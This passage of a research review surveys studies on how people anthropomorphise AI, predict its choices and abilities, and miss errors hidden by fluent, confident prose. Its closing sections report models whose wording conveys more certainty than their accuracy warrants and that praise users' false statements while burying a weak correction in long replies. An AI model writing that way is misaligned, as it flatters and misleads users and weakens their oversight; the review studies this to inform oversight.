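Wording might also shape what readers believe, whatever the writer meant. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Each person read seven or eight pages about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and purchases. One version of the text included a remark that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and the other replaced it with a description of the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and how far testing can prevent harm.

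The humanlike wording made no substantial difference to readers' answers. Another group's views did shift after reading articles warning of catastrophe, so the experiment could detect a change. That group also later described a chatbot in more humanlike terms. Hou and colleagues caution that years of repeated exposure to humanlike wording could still change people's views, even though one sitting did not. Even so, their result weakens the case that journalists' word choices shape what people believe about AI.

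Ibrahim and Cheng are less concerned with vocabulary than with methods, where a human assumption can remain after an author has removed every "understands" from the text. They identify five such assumptions:

- Humanlike ways of working are best for models, so models should reason in words.
- A safe model should reason explicitly about human values.
- Tests of ability should resemble tests for people.
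- Humanlike behaviour, such as a false statement, deserves a humanlike explanation, such as an intention to deceive.
- People should interact with models through conversation.

The assumption about tests affects oversight most directly. A high score indicates much broader ability only if a model's skills carry over between tasks as a person's do. Ibrahim and Cheng cite evidence that models do worse on tasks and wordings that were rare in their training text, even when the task is no harder. Exams written for people aren't designed to test for this. Ibrahim and Cheng recommend starting from the fact that developers trained the model to predict text, and working out which failures that would produce.

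They do not want researchers to give up human comparisons, which have often been productive. For example, having a model write out its reasoning step by step, an idea borrowed from people, improved performance on complex tasks. Researchers may also choose human exams because they are available and easy to explain, not because they think of the model as a student. Still, the tests researchers choose are better evidence than the verbs they use, because the tests determine which faults they can find.

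### Surveys about consciousness

In 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans directly whether ChatGPT was capable of conscious experience. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, announced that two-thirds of people think such tools have some degree of consciousness, and that frequent users were more likely to think so. Live Science ran the headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. Both descriptions overstate the result. Participants answered on a scale from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100. The two-thirds were everyone who chose 2 or more, which would include anyone who thought consciousness very unlikely but would not rule it out.

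Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked the question again in July and August 2024, about 13 months after the first survey, for *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Of 410 Americans, 57 per cent chose a number above 1, down from 67 per cent in the first survey. The median answer was 6 out of 100. The comparison is imperfect because the second study also included a quiz with advice supposedly from ChatGPT. But the quiz is unlikely to have caused the fall, since people who took it first gave slightly higher ratings, if anything.

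This drop occurred over roughly the same months that metaphors for AI became more human. The two findings are compatible, because a person can compare AI to a teacher because it explains things without thinking that it feels anything. Colombatto and colleagues also asked about 20 specific mental states. Ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for states connected with intelligence, such as knowing, reasoning and planning, and 12 for states connected with feeling, such as fear and happiness. The intelligence ratings are more relevant to whether people check an answer.

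*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found similar scepticism by asking people for probabilities. In May 2024 the median American adult put the chance that any AI system already had subjective experience at 5 per cent, and the median AI researcher put it at 1 per cent. Their median estimates for 2034 were much higher, at 30 and 25 per cent respectively. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a growing public readiness to regard current technology as conscious. Surveys do show that many people won't rule this out, but the closest thing to a repeated measurement suggests that this readiness has declined.

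### A Turing test, and the evidence since 2024

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in typed conversation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports such a test. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the program half the time.

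| Program | Interrogators who took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a humanlike character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play the same character | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. The test is harder than the one Clark and colleagues gave readers of GPT-3, since an interrogator can ask anything and compare the replies side by side. GPT-4.5 had been instructed to write like a young, rather introverted person who uses slang, and without those instructions its share fell to 36 per cent. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, did no better without such instructions than Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s.

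By 2025, a leading model could pass as human in a short chat, but the politeness and tidy paragraphs of everyday assistants had become recognisable as a machine's style. In July 2024, for *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues showed 350 Americans samples of model output. Two people rated each sample, and at least one of them found something humanlike in about 80 per cent of the samples, although the task asked them to look for it. But Cheng's account of the study quotes a participant who was unimpressed by a friendly opening line because so many AI programs begin with one. As people get used to chatbots, a manner that once seemed human can come to seem mechanical, so AI could seem more alien again even if the models don't change.

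Nobody appears to have continued the metaphor series beyond August 2024, and newer surveys ask different questions. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29 per cent, while robots and science fiction drew 8 per cent and search engines 3 per cent. Pew had not asked this before, so the answers cannot show a trend, but they suggest that a conversational program is now the most common picture of AI. The share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28 per cent in August 2024 to 44 per cent in February 2026. People still do not see AI as human in every respect. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll from early summer 2026 in which three-quarters of Americans considered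 AI incapable of making ethical decisions.

Good evidence supports the claim that AI systems came to seem more human, both for the United States in 2023 and 2024 and for what people can detect in a short conversation. The evidence is weaker for the two years since, when the models changed most and nobody repeated the best measurement. Americans increasingly described AI as a helpful, warm and somewhat less competent companion, but most continued to doubt that it feels anything. People could therefore expect humanlike knowledge and reasoning from a system they do not believe is conscious.

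## Whether people predict an AI's choices and abilities as if it were a person

Someone who compares AI to a teacher may still expect it to behave like a machine. Researchers have tested what people expect by asking them to predict both a model's choices when there is no correct answer, such as how much money to risk, and its abilities, such as which maths problems it can solve.

### Predicting GPT-4o's choices

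He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, report an experiment from January 2025 in which 300 Americans made nine economic choices for small sums of real money. The participants then predicted the average choice an AI chatbot had made for a busy user in each of the same nine problems and one new one. A prediction within 10 per cent of the chatbot's average earned 10 cents. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants did not know this.

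The problems involved risking tokens, waiting for a larger payment, giving tokens to a stranger, and playing two games. One game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the other, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

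| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens wagered out of 100 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Number picked in the guessing game | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |

The score is what He and colleagues call relative prediction accuracy. If P is the average prediction, Y the AI's average choice and X the average human choice, then:

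relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

A score of 1 means the prediction matched the AI's choice, 0 means it matched the average person's, and 0.5 means it was equally far from both. In the wager, people risked 31.99 tokens and predicted that the AI would risk 36.48, but it risked 11.77. The prediction was 24.71 tokens from the AI's choice and 4.49 from the human one, for a total of 29.20, so the score is 1 − 24.71/29.20, or 0.154. Across the nine problems that people had also faced themselves, scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20. People expected the AI to choose much more like them than it did, which is anthropomorphic projection.

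The formula measures distance but not direction. In the wager, people expected the AI to be slightly bolder than they were, but it was far more cautious. In the other eight problems, the average prediction moved from the human choice towards GPT-4o's, though not nearly far enough, so participants apparently had some idea of how the AI would differ from them.

The participants' errors were also understandable, because AI models differ a great deal from one another. He and colleagues put the same problems to three more models. Of 100 tokens to share with a stranger, GPT-4o gave away 49, the smaller GPT-4o-mini 31, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. The participants' prediction of 32 was almost exactly right for GPT-4o-mini, and in a few problems their predictions were closer to the choices of one of the smaller models than to those of people. A guess near normal human behaviour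 was a sensible hedge for someone who knew only that "an AI chatbot" had made the choice.

On some problems, though, the predictions were too human whichever of the four models the participants had in mind. In the guessing game, all four picked numbers between 22 and 34, while people predicted 49. All four also asked for much less compensation for waiting an extra month for a payment than people expected.

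### Self-projection, experience and delegation

Participants who wagered more predicted that the AI would wager more, and generous participants predicted a more generous AI. He and colleagues call this self-projection, as distinct from anthropomorphic projection, which concerns the average prediction. For each extra token a participant wagered, the predicted AI wager was about 0.37 tokens higher. The corresponding figure was 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma and between 0.35 and 0.49 in all the other problems.

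Some participants might have remembered their own answers and repeated them as predictions. The tenth problem, which involved giving away some of 200 tokens, helps to rule this out because participants had not faced it themselves. Those who had been generous in the other giving problems still predicted that the AI would be generous. Participants' wagers were much less closely related to this prediction, so people seem to project a particular trait, such as generosity, onto the AI.

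In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead of an AI's. These participants projected their own choices onto people about as strongly as earlier participants had onto AI, with the figures for AI averaging 0.87 times those for people. But their predictions were far more accurate. They expected others to give away 24 of 100 tokens, and the others gave 20. They expected an average of 49 in the guessing game, which was correct. Self-projection worked better for the new participants because other people are similar to them on average.

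Participants who used AI at least two days a week, or paid for it, did not predict GPT-4o's choices any better than the others, nor did they project themselves onto it significantly less. This may be because somebody who uses a chatbot to write emails learns little about how it gambles. Participants who agreed that AI makes decisions similar to people's had errors about 8 per cent smaller than the rest, which is some evidence against the idea that believing in the resemblance causes the bad predictions. Errors were also about 15 per cent smaller among the 11 per cent of participants who copied text from the study's web pages, some of whom may have been asking a chatbot what it would do.

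To work out the losses these misperceptions could cause, He and colleagues built a mathematical model of a person making a decision. The person can study the problem, which takes effort but leads to the best choice. They can also take a default action without studying it, or delegate the decision to an AI. The loss from an action is the square of its distance from the ideal action, so an AI that misses by b causes a loss of b². Someone prone to anthropomorphic projection expects the AI to miss by only r × b, where r is less than 1, and therefore expects a loss of r²b².

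Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default action loses 100 on average and r is 0.5. An AI that misses by 22 appears to lose 11², or 121, so the person never uses it. The developers then improve the AI so that it misses by 18. It appears to lose 81, and the person delegates every decision that would take more than 81 units of effort to study. The true loss is 324, over three times that of the default action. The improvement has made the person worse off, because the AI now seems better than the default action but is still worse.

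In this model, self-projection also leads people to delegate too much, except for those with very unusual preferences, who can tell that the AI's choice won't suit them. Nobody in the experiment delegated anything, so it's uncertain how often people make this mistake in practice.

### Expecting a cleverer player

People can also err in the opposite direction, even in the same guessing game. If every player reasons that the others will aim below the average, and that the others know this too, the numbers fall step by step to zero. A low number therefore suggests that a player expects opponents to reason carefully. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students in Edinburgh played against two other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. They picked 29 on average against people and 23 against the models.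 Those who picked zero against the models said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

The models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both picked 50, which suggests no strategic reasoning. The students had overestimated their opponents, whereas He and colleagues' participants underestimated GPT-4o, expecting a number near 50 when it picked 24. The students' mistake didn't hurt their results, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who both pick 50, but it still shows that people don't always expect an AI to behave as a person would. Barak and Costa-Gomes tested university students, mostly chosen from quantitative subjects, and those with the strongest strategic reasoning accounted for most of the shift. The students also knew that they were facing ChatGPT and Claude and had just played against people, which may have drawn their attention to the difference.

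### Generalising from one answer to another

Unlike choices about money, much of the work people give an AI has a right answer. Someone who has seen a chatbot answer a few questions has to judge what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this step from observed answers to expected ones the human generalisation function. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them the model's answer to another, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of test, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

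For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate at all. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, would be unlikely to change anyone's opinion of a model's arithmetic. People expect a model's ability to carry over between tasks that seem related, as they would with a person, but not to every task.

These expectations sometimes failed badly. After people saw Llama 2, an open model from Meta, correctly work out a quantity in economics, they became more confident that it could do a short sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. Their inference would have been sound for a person, because an economics student who could do the calculation would rarely fail the sum. In another case, the model kept track of which footballer was playing in which position, then failed on a nearly identical puzzle.

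A more capable model can therefore make more mistakes in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and users know this and give it only arithmetic. A second model can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus, and users who see it solve an advanced problem give it all three kinds of work. If the three kinds are equally common, the first model gets everything right and the second gets a third of its work wrong.

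Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. They trained a program on the survey answers to estimate what people would believe after seeing a given response, then scored those beliefs against the models' real answers. The scoring rule uses a weight, α, to set how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least α/(1 + α) confident that it is right, which is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99.

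| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

Higher scores mean people's expectations fit the model better. Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for the least cautious user and worst for the most cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can inspire false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. The reversal is small, though, and it is based on estimated beliefs and 500 sampled pairs of questions. The researchers did not observe anyone using GPT-4 for high-stakes work. The language models in the survey were also unnamed, so people could not use anything they knew about GPT-4 in particular.

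### Projected difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied one inference in more detail. A pupil who solves a hard maths problem can probably solve an easy one, and a pupil who fails an easy problem will probably fail a hard one. People who apply this to AI are assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for it too. Dreyfuss and Raux express the assumption as a weighted average:

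perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The weight λ is 0 for someone who does not project human difficulty at all, and 1 for someone who does so completely.

Researchers gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school tests to adults recruited online and to ChatGPT 3.5. The adults got 67 per cent right and ChatGPT 82 per cent. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard, so a problem's difficulty for people did not help predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

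People still predicted ChatGPT's performance from how hard the problems were for humans. 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted a random person's. The first group expected ChatGPT to solve about 90 per cent of the easiest problems and 65 per cent of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. The second group expected a person to solve 85 per cent of the easiest and 30 per cent of the hardest. Participants also saw how the AI had done on one problem and then revised their prediction about another. A success raised their expectations more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy for people.

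Dreyfuss and Raux found that as problems got harder, people's expectations of ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as their expectations of a person. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people's performance, expectations of a person fell at a similarly gradual rate. The difference seems to suggest that people only partly project human abilities onto ChatGPT, but participants may instead have thought of it more as a person who was very good at maths than as an average person.

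An earlier experiment suggests something similar for general knowledge. In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. Those who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of three points, and another person to beat them by less than one.

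Kelly and colleagues had matched question-answering models from before ChatGPT to real people of about the same accuracy on each topic. The other participants saw the true scores after every set, but they still expected the AI's abilities to be more uniform across topics than a person's. For instance, an AI that was good at art history and bad at maths would have surprised them more than a person with the same strengths. So people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, possibly more than they expect this of a person. They also relied less on their own scores when judging the AI than when judging a person, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they had simply mistaken it for someone like themselves.

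Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether a humanlike presentation encourages projection. In this experiment, 117 participants repeatedly assigned blue or green maths problems to either a person or an AI, and saw whether each answer was right. People solved 78 per cent of the blue problems and 23 per cent of the green ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both, so the best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI. After 60 rounds, participants chose who would do a final ten problems of each colour.

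Half of the participants saw an AI that had a name, appeared to type its answers and was described in the instructions as an active agent. The others saw a "black box" without these features. With the humanlike version, 34 per cent of participants used the AI for every problem and 55 per cent found the best policy, compared with 15 per cent and 73 per cent with the black box. Using the AI for every problem made only a small difference to the score, since it would get about 13 of the final 20 right on average and the best policy about 14. The mistake was also easy to avoid, because colours marked the two kinds of problem and participants had 60 chances to learn. The humanlike version combined several features, so it is unclear from this experiment which of them mattered.

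Projection can also make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed over 900 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about brands of baby food, but the first is a mistake a person might make and the second is much stranger. After seeing the stranger kind of mistake, 39 per cent of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who had seen the more understandable kind. Dewey was highly accurate overall, so parents who left because of a strange mistake may have given up a useful tool.

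### Jagged abilities and the diagram experiment

The term "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants access to GPT-4. As He and colleagues describe it, the model did well on some tasks and poorly on others that seemed similar, and access to it could make the consultants' work worse on a task it did poorly. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the loss to consultants who misjudged whether the model could do a task. The consultants were highly trained and knew this kind of problem well, but that didn't enable them to judge which parts of it GPT-4 could do.

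If people judge an AI by human standards, a mistake on an easy task should reduce their reliance on it more than a mistake on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected this effect but largely did not find it. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a line, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. The researchers put one, three or five errors in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

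Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. They paid with money they had received for the study. Someone who thinks success is 60 per cent likely and only wants to maximise their earnings should bid up to 30 cents.

| What participants had seen | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One error | 27 cents |
| Three errors | 24 cents |
| Five errors | 21 cents |
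| Errors on the simplest diagrams | 23 cents |
| Errors on the most complex diagrams | 25 cents |

Participants bid less when there were more errors, but whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 5 cents, so a strong extra aversion to errors on simple diagrams is unlikely in this setting, though a weak one is possible.

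Easy mistakes lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than hard mistakes did. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy mistakes than after five hard ones, while those who followed AI more closely did not. The difference between these groups comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating, but it is plausible that people who have heard about AI's odd failures are less shocked by one.

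Anthis and colleagues explain the main result by separating two properties of a system. Alignment, in their sense, is how well the system's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about that pattern. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, which is very unlike a person, but everyone knows this and relies on it without hesitation. The diagram tool's failures were fairly clear even when they occurred on the simple diagrams, because participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then read a summary. Anthis and colleagues expect that an obscure pattern, such as failures triggered by unusual characters in a label, would put people off more than a clear but unexpected one.

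The distinction helps reconcile their result with that of Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants in the belief experiment saw only one success or failure and had to guess the rest. With so little evidence, the obvious guide was how hard a task is for people. Ordinary chatbot use probably falls between the two experiments, since users see many answers but no summary of them. Users also often have to spot mistakes in well-written prose themselves, which is harder than being told which answers were wrong, as participants in both experiments were.

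Average bids are an incomplete measure, however. Someone who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. For oversight, whether people know which diagrams to check matters more than whether they use the tool.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of 2026, ranging from the question-answering systems of early 2023 to GPT-4o in January 2025. In the diagram experiment, the model is unnamed and the researchers planted the errors. Some of the specific mismatches have surely disappeared, since today's leading models would solve almost all of the school problems that ChatGPT 3.5 got wrong. Someone who still expects a model to fail a third of the hardest problems would now underestimate it at every level of difficulty.

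Models have improved, but their abilities are still uneven. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, a 2026 paper, tested whether models that reason well about science can also predict its advances, and found that they do not reliably do so. Its comparison with people again used GPT-4o. Given the same evidence, people correctly answered 73 per cent of yes-or-no questions about advances in AI, while GPT-4o correctly answered 52.5 per cent, barely better than chance. An examiner who had seen only a model's answers to science questions might have expected it to forecast better.

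Expectations also seem slow to change with use. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people completed three tasks with one of several GPT or Claude models. Before they began, a page gave the model's name and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, but it sometimes described a stronger or weaker model than the one they were using. Their evaluations reflected the expectations set by the page more than the model's performance. Those expectations came from a product description, not from projecting human traits onto the model, but the same slowness to change would make projection harder to correct through experience.

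He and colleagues accept that future models may choose more as people expect them to, which would reduce anthropomorphic projection even if people learned nothing. They think self-projection is likely to last longer. If a cautious person and a bold person each expect the same model to share their attitude to risk, but it would make the same choice for both, at least one of them is wrong, however good the model is.

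## Whether fluent and confident writing hides mistakes

Ordinary users have to find an AI's mistakes themselves, unlike the participants in the experiments on school problems and diagrams. Users may rely on two of the oversight intuitions described earlier: that mistakes show in the wording, and that confidence is a sign of knowledge.

### Why good writing seems true

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a piece of information. It is distinct from the fluency of a text's prose, but good prose is usually easier to take in. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested whether ease alone makes a statement seem true. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones more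 often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. Few participants can have known where Osorno is, though, and ease of reading probably matters less to someone who knows the answer.

People also draw conclusions about whoever produced the text. In a 2024 review of language and thought in large language models, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish knowledge of words and grammar from the abilities needed to use language in the world, such as reasoning and factual knowledge. They call it a fallacy to conclude that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. Some of their evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, who may lose most of their language and still solve arithmetic and logic problems, so the two kinds of ability depend on partly different areas of the brain.

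Healthy adults who write fluently about a subject usually know something about it. Writing a competent page about kidney disease takes vocabulary that people rarely acquire without studying kidney disease. A language model, however, gets practice in grammar and style from every sentence in its training text, while a particular fact about a rare kidney disease may appear in only a handful of documents. It can therefore write equally well about things it has learned thoroughly and things it has barely encountered.

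Fluency is still some evidence of a model's overall accuracy. GPT-4 was more fluent than GPT-2 and also got more facts right, so a reader choosing between them would have done well to pick the more fluent one. But an overseer has usually already chosen a model and has to decide which of its answers to check. Fluency can't guide that decision if the answers are all equally well written.

### Translations and programming answers

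Machine translation lets researchers study fluency in a system with no personality. A bad translation can do harm. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Martindale and Carpuat (2018), who mention the case in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people in the United States five translated news passages that supposedly came from one system. For each passage, participants rated their trust in the system, read a human translation and rated their trust again.

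Every participant saw the same good translations in the first three positions and the last. The fourth translation was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but wrong in meaning for the third. Martindale and Carpuat expected the misleading translation to reduce trust the most, because readers would feel deceived once they saw the human version. Instead, average trust in the system fell by 1.19 (from 3.50 to 2.31) after the clumsy translation and by only 0.21 after the misleading one. The smaller drop was not significant compared with the group that saw only good translations. Participants also didn't lower their rating of the misleading translation after reading the human one.

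The clumsy translation was also fairly inaccurate, and about half of its otherwise attentive readers misunderstood it, so their loss of trust was not just a reaction to style. The misleading translation's small effect is harder to explain. Some participants may not have noticed that it disagreed with the human translation, since nobody checked whether they had understood the human one and nothing depended on their answers. The experiment also used only one passage of each kind, so Martindale and Carpuat rightly call it a pilot.

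Code is easier to check than a translation from a language you can't read, because a programmer can run it to see whether it works. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, to the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. They found that 52 per cent of the answers contained incorrect information. Only 2 per cent of the errors in its code were mistakes in the programming language's grammar, which a computer would have rejected at once, while 48 per cent were errors of logic.

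Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They had 20 minutes and up to eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. They could search the web and run the code, but could not use Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39 per cent of the time. Seven blamed explanations that seemed logical and insightful and solutions that were easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing an error, which is not surprising with so few participants.

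The programmers preferred the human answers 65 per cent of the time and rated them as more correct on average. When they did prefer ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would have given a wrong ChatGPT answer about 63 per cent of the time, because five of the eight were incorrect. The study shows that people with the means to check still miss many errors in well-written answers, but it does not show how many they would have caught in clumsier ones, because nobody rewrote the same mistakes in worse prose.

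Knowing about the danger may not be enough to avoid it. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three members of their research team assess four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds. The prompts in the last round were about things that did not exist. When asked about an imaginary "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels, Gemini described its topics and outcomes, with credible references on related subjects. When asked about changes in an imaginary UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the same field, which the researchers considered speculative and misleading. None of the three evaluators reported the problem.

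The evaluators tended to value long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links were dead. In human work, a long list of sources usually means that somebody has done some reading, so this is another sign of effort that a model can easily produce. However, the evaluators were only three colleagues, and they often confused the criteria they were supposed to apply. Oliveira and colleagues also had no comparison group, so their explanation that polished form makes readers less careful fits the cases but remains a hypothesis.

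### Confidence in the model and confidence in its wording

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so when it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability it gave its answer, which they call its confidence. The model is well calibrated if answers given a probability of 70 per cent are right about 70 per cent of the time. Models are often reasonably well calibrated, but users normally see only the text.

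Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers pick up on this confidence. They showed 301 Americans questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did.

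In a second experiment, the researchers used explanations of three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that a low-confidence answer began with an expression of doubt, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

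Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Anyone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high. This does not explain the effect of length, though, or the difficulty of telling right answers from wrong ones. The models had useful information about where they were likely to fail, but their ordinary prose did not convey it.

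Post-training may be part of the cause. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) cites earlier findings that base models are very well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but become less so after training to be helpful. In its own test with exam questions, people and models were each reasonably well calibrated alone, but people working with a model were substantially less well calibrated. Developers often train models on users' preferences, and users seem to prefer answers that sound certain. Training for other agreeable qualities may also make models less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to be warm raised their rate of wrong answers by about 7 percentage points.

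People may also respond differently to expressions of certainty in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages and include a phrase such as "I think" or "It's definitely" in every answer. They then recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese who also spoke English. These participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of an AI's reply. For each question, they chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

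| Language | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Confident openings people relied on | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The last column multiplies the other two. For English, 0.113 × 0.663 is about 0.075, an estimated 7.5 per cent chance that a confidently worded answer is wrong and the person relies on it anyway. This estimate combines the model's mistakes on exam questions with people's choices about geography. It also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, but a reader who saw the full answer might sometimes notice it was absurd.

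GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, while the Llama models were about equally accurate either way. Participants relied most on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", less on explicitly confident ones, and least on hedged replies. Models also rarely hedge unless asked, so a reader may take the absence of doubt as a sign of knowledge.

Most of GPT-4o's phrases in Japanese were hedges, but this did not necessarily make Japanese speakers safer. Rathi and colleagues found that they were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than they were in English. "I think" conveys less doubt in a language where polite speakers hedge routinely. Teaching a model to hedge as English speakers do, and then translating its phrases, would therefore not necessarily solve the problem in other languages.

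### Corrections that readers miss

A well-written answer can also hide the user's own mistake. If a student asks for search terms to study a false statement, a model may suggest some and mention somewhere in its reply that the statement "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested whether people notice such corrections. The researchers put false statements to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. When the prompt asked for study help or academic papers, 65 per cent of the replies contained some pushback. Fewer than half of those replies typically stated outright that the statement was wrong, and many also praised or affirmed it. The replies averaged 47 lines, of which two or three contained the pushback.

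Next, 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply to each. They had to list three search terms from each reply, so they read as a student might, for a purpose other than checking facts.

| What the reply contained | Ratings that called the statement inaccurate afterwards, English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
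| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |
| Only indirect pushback | 28.7% | 28.6% |

Even after an explicit refutation, participants rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time. Explicit refutation was the only kind of reply that reliably moved English and German speakers' opinions in the right direction. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback did so significantly, a result that has no obvious explanation and needs to be replicated. The Chinese speakers were also more educated, so the difference may not be due to language.

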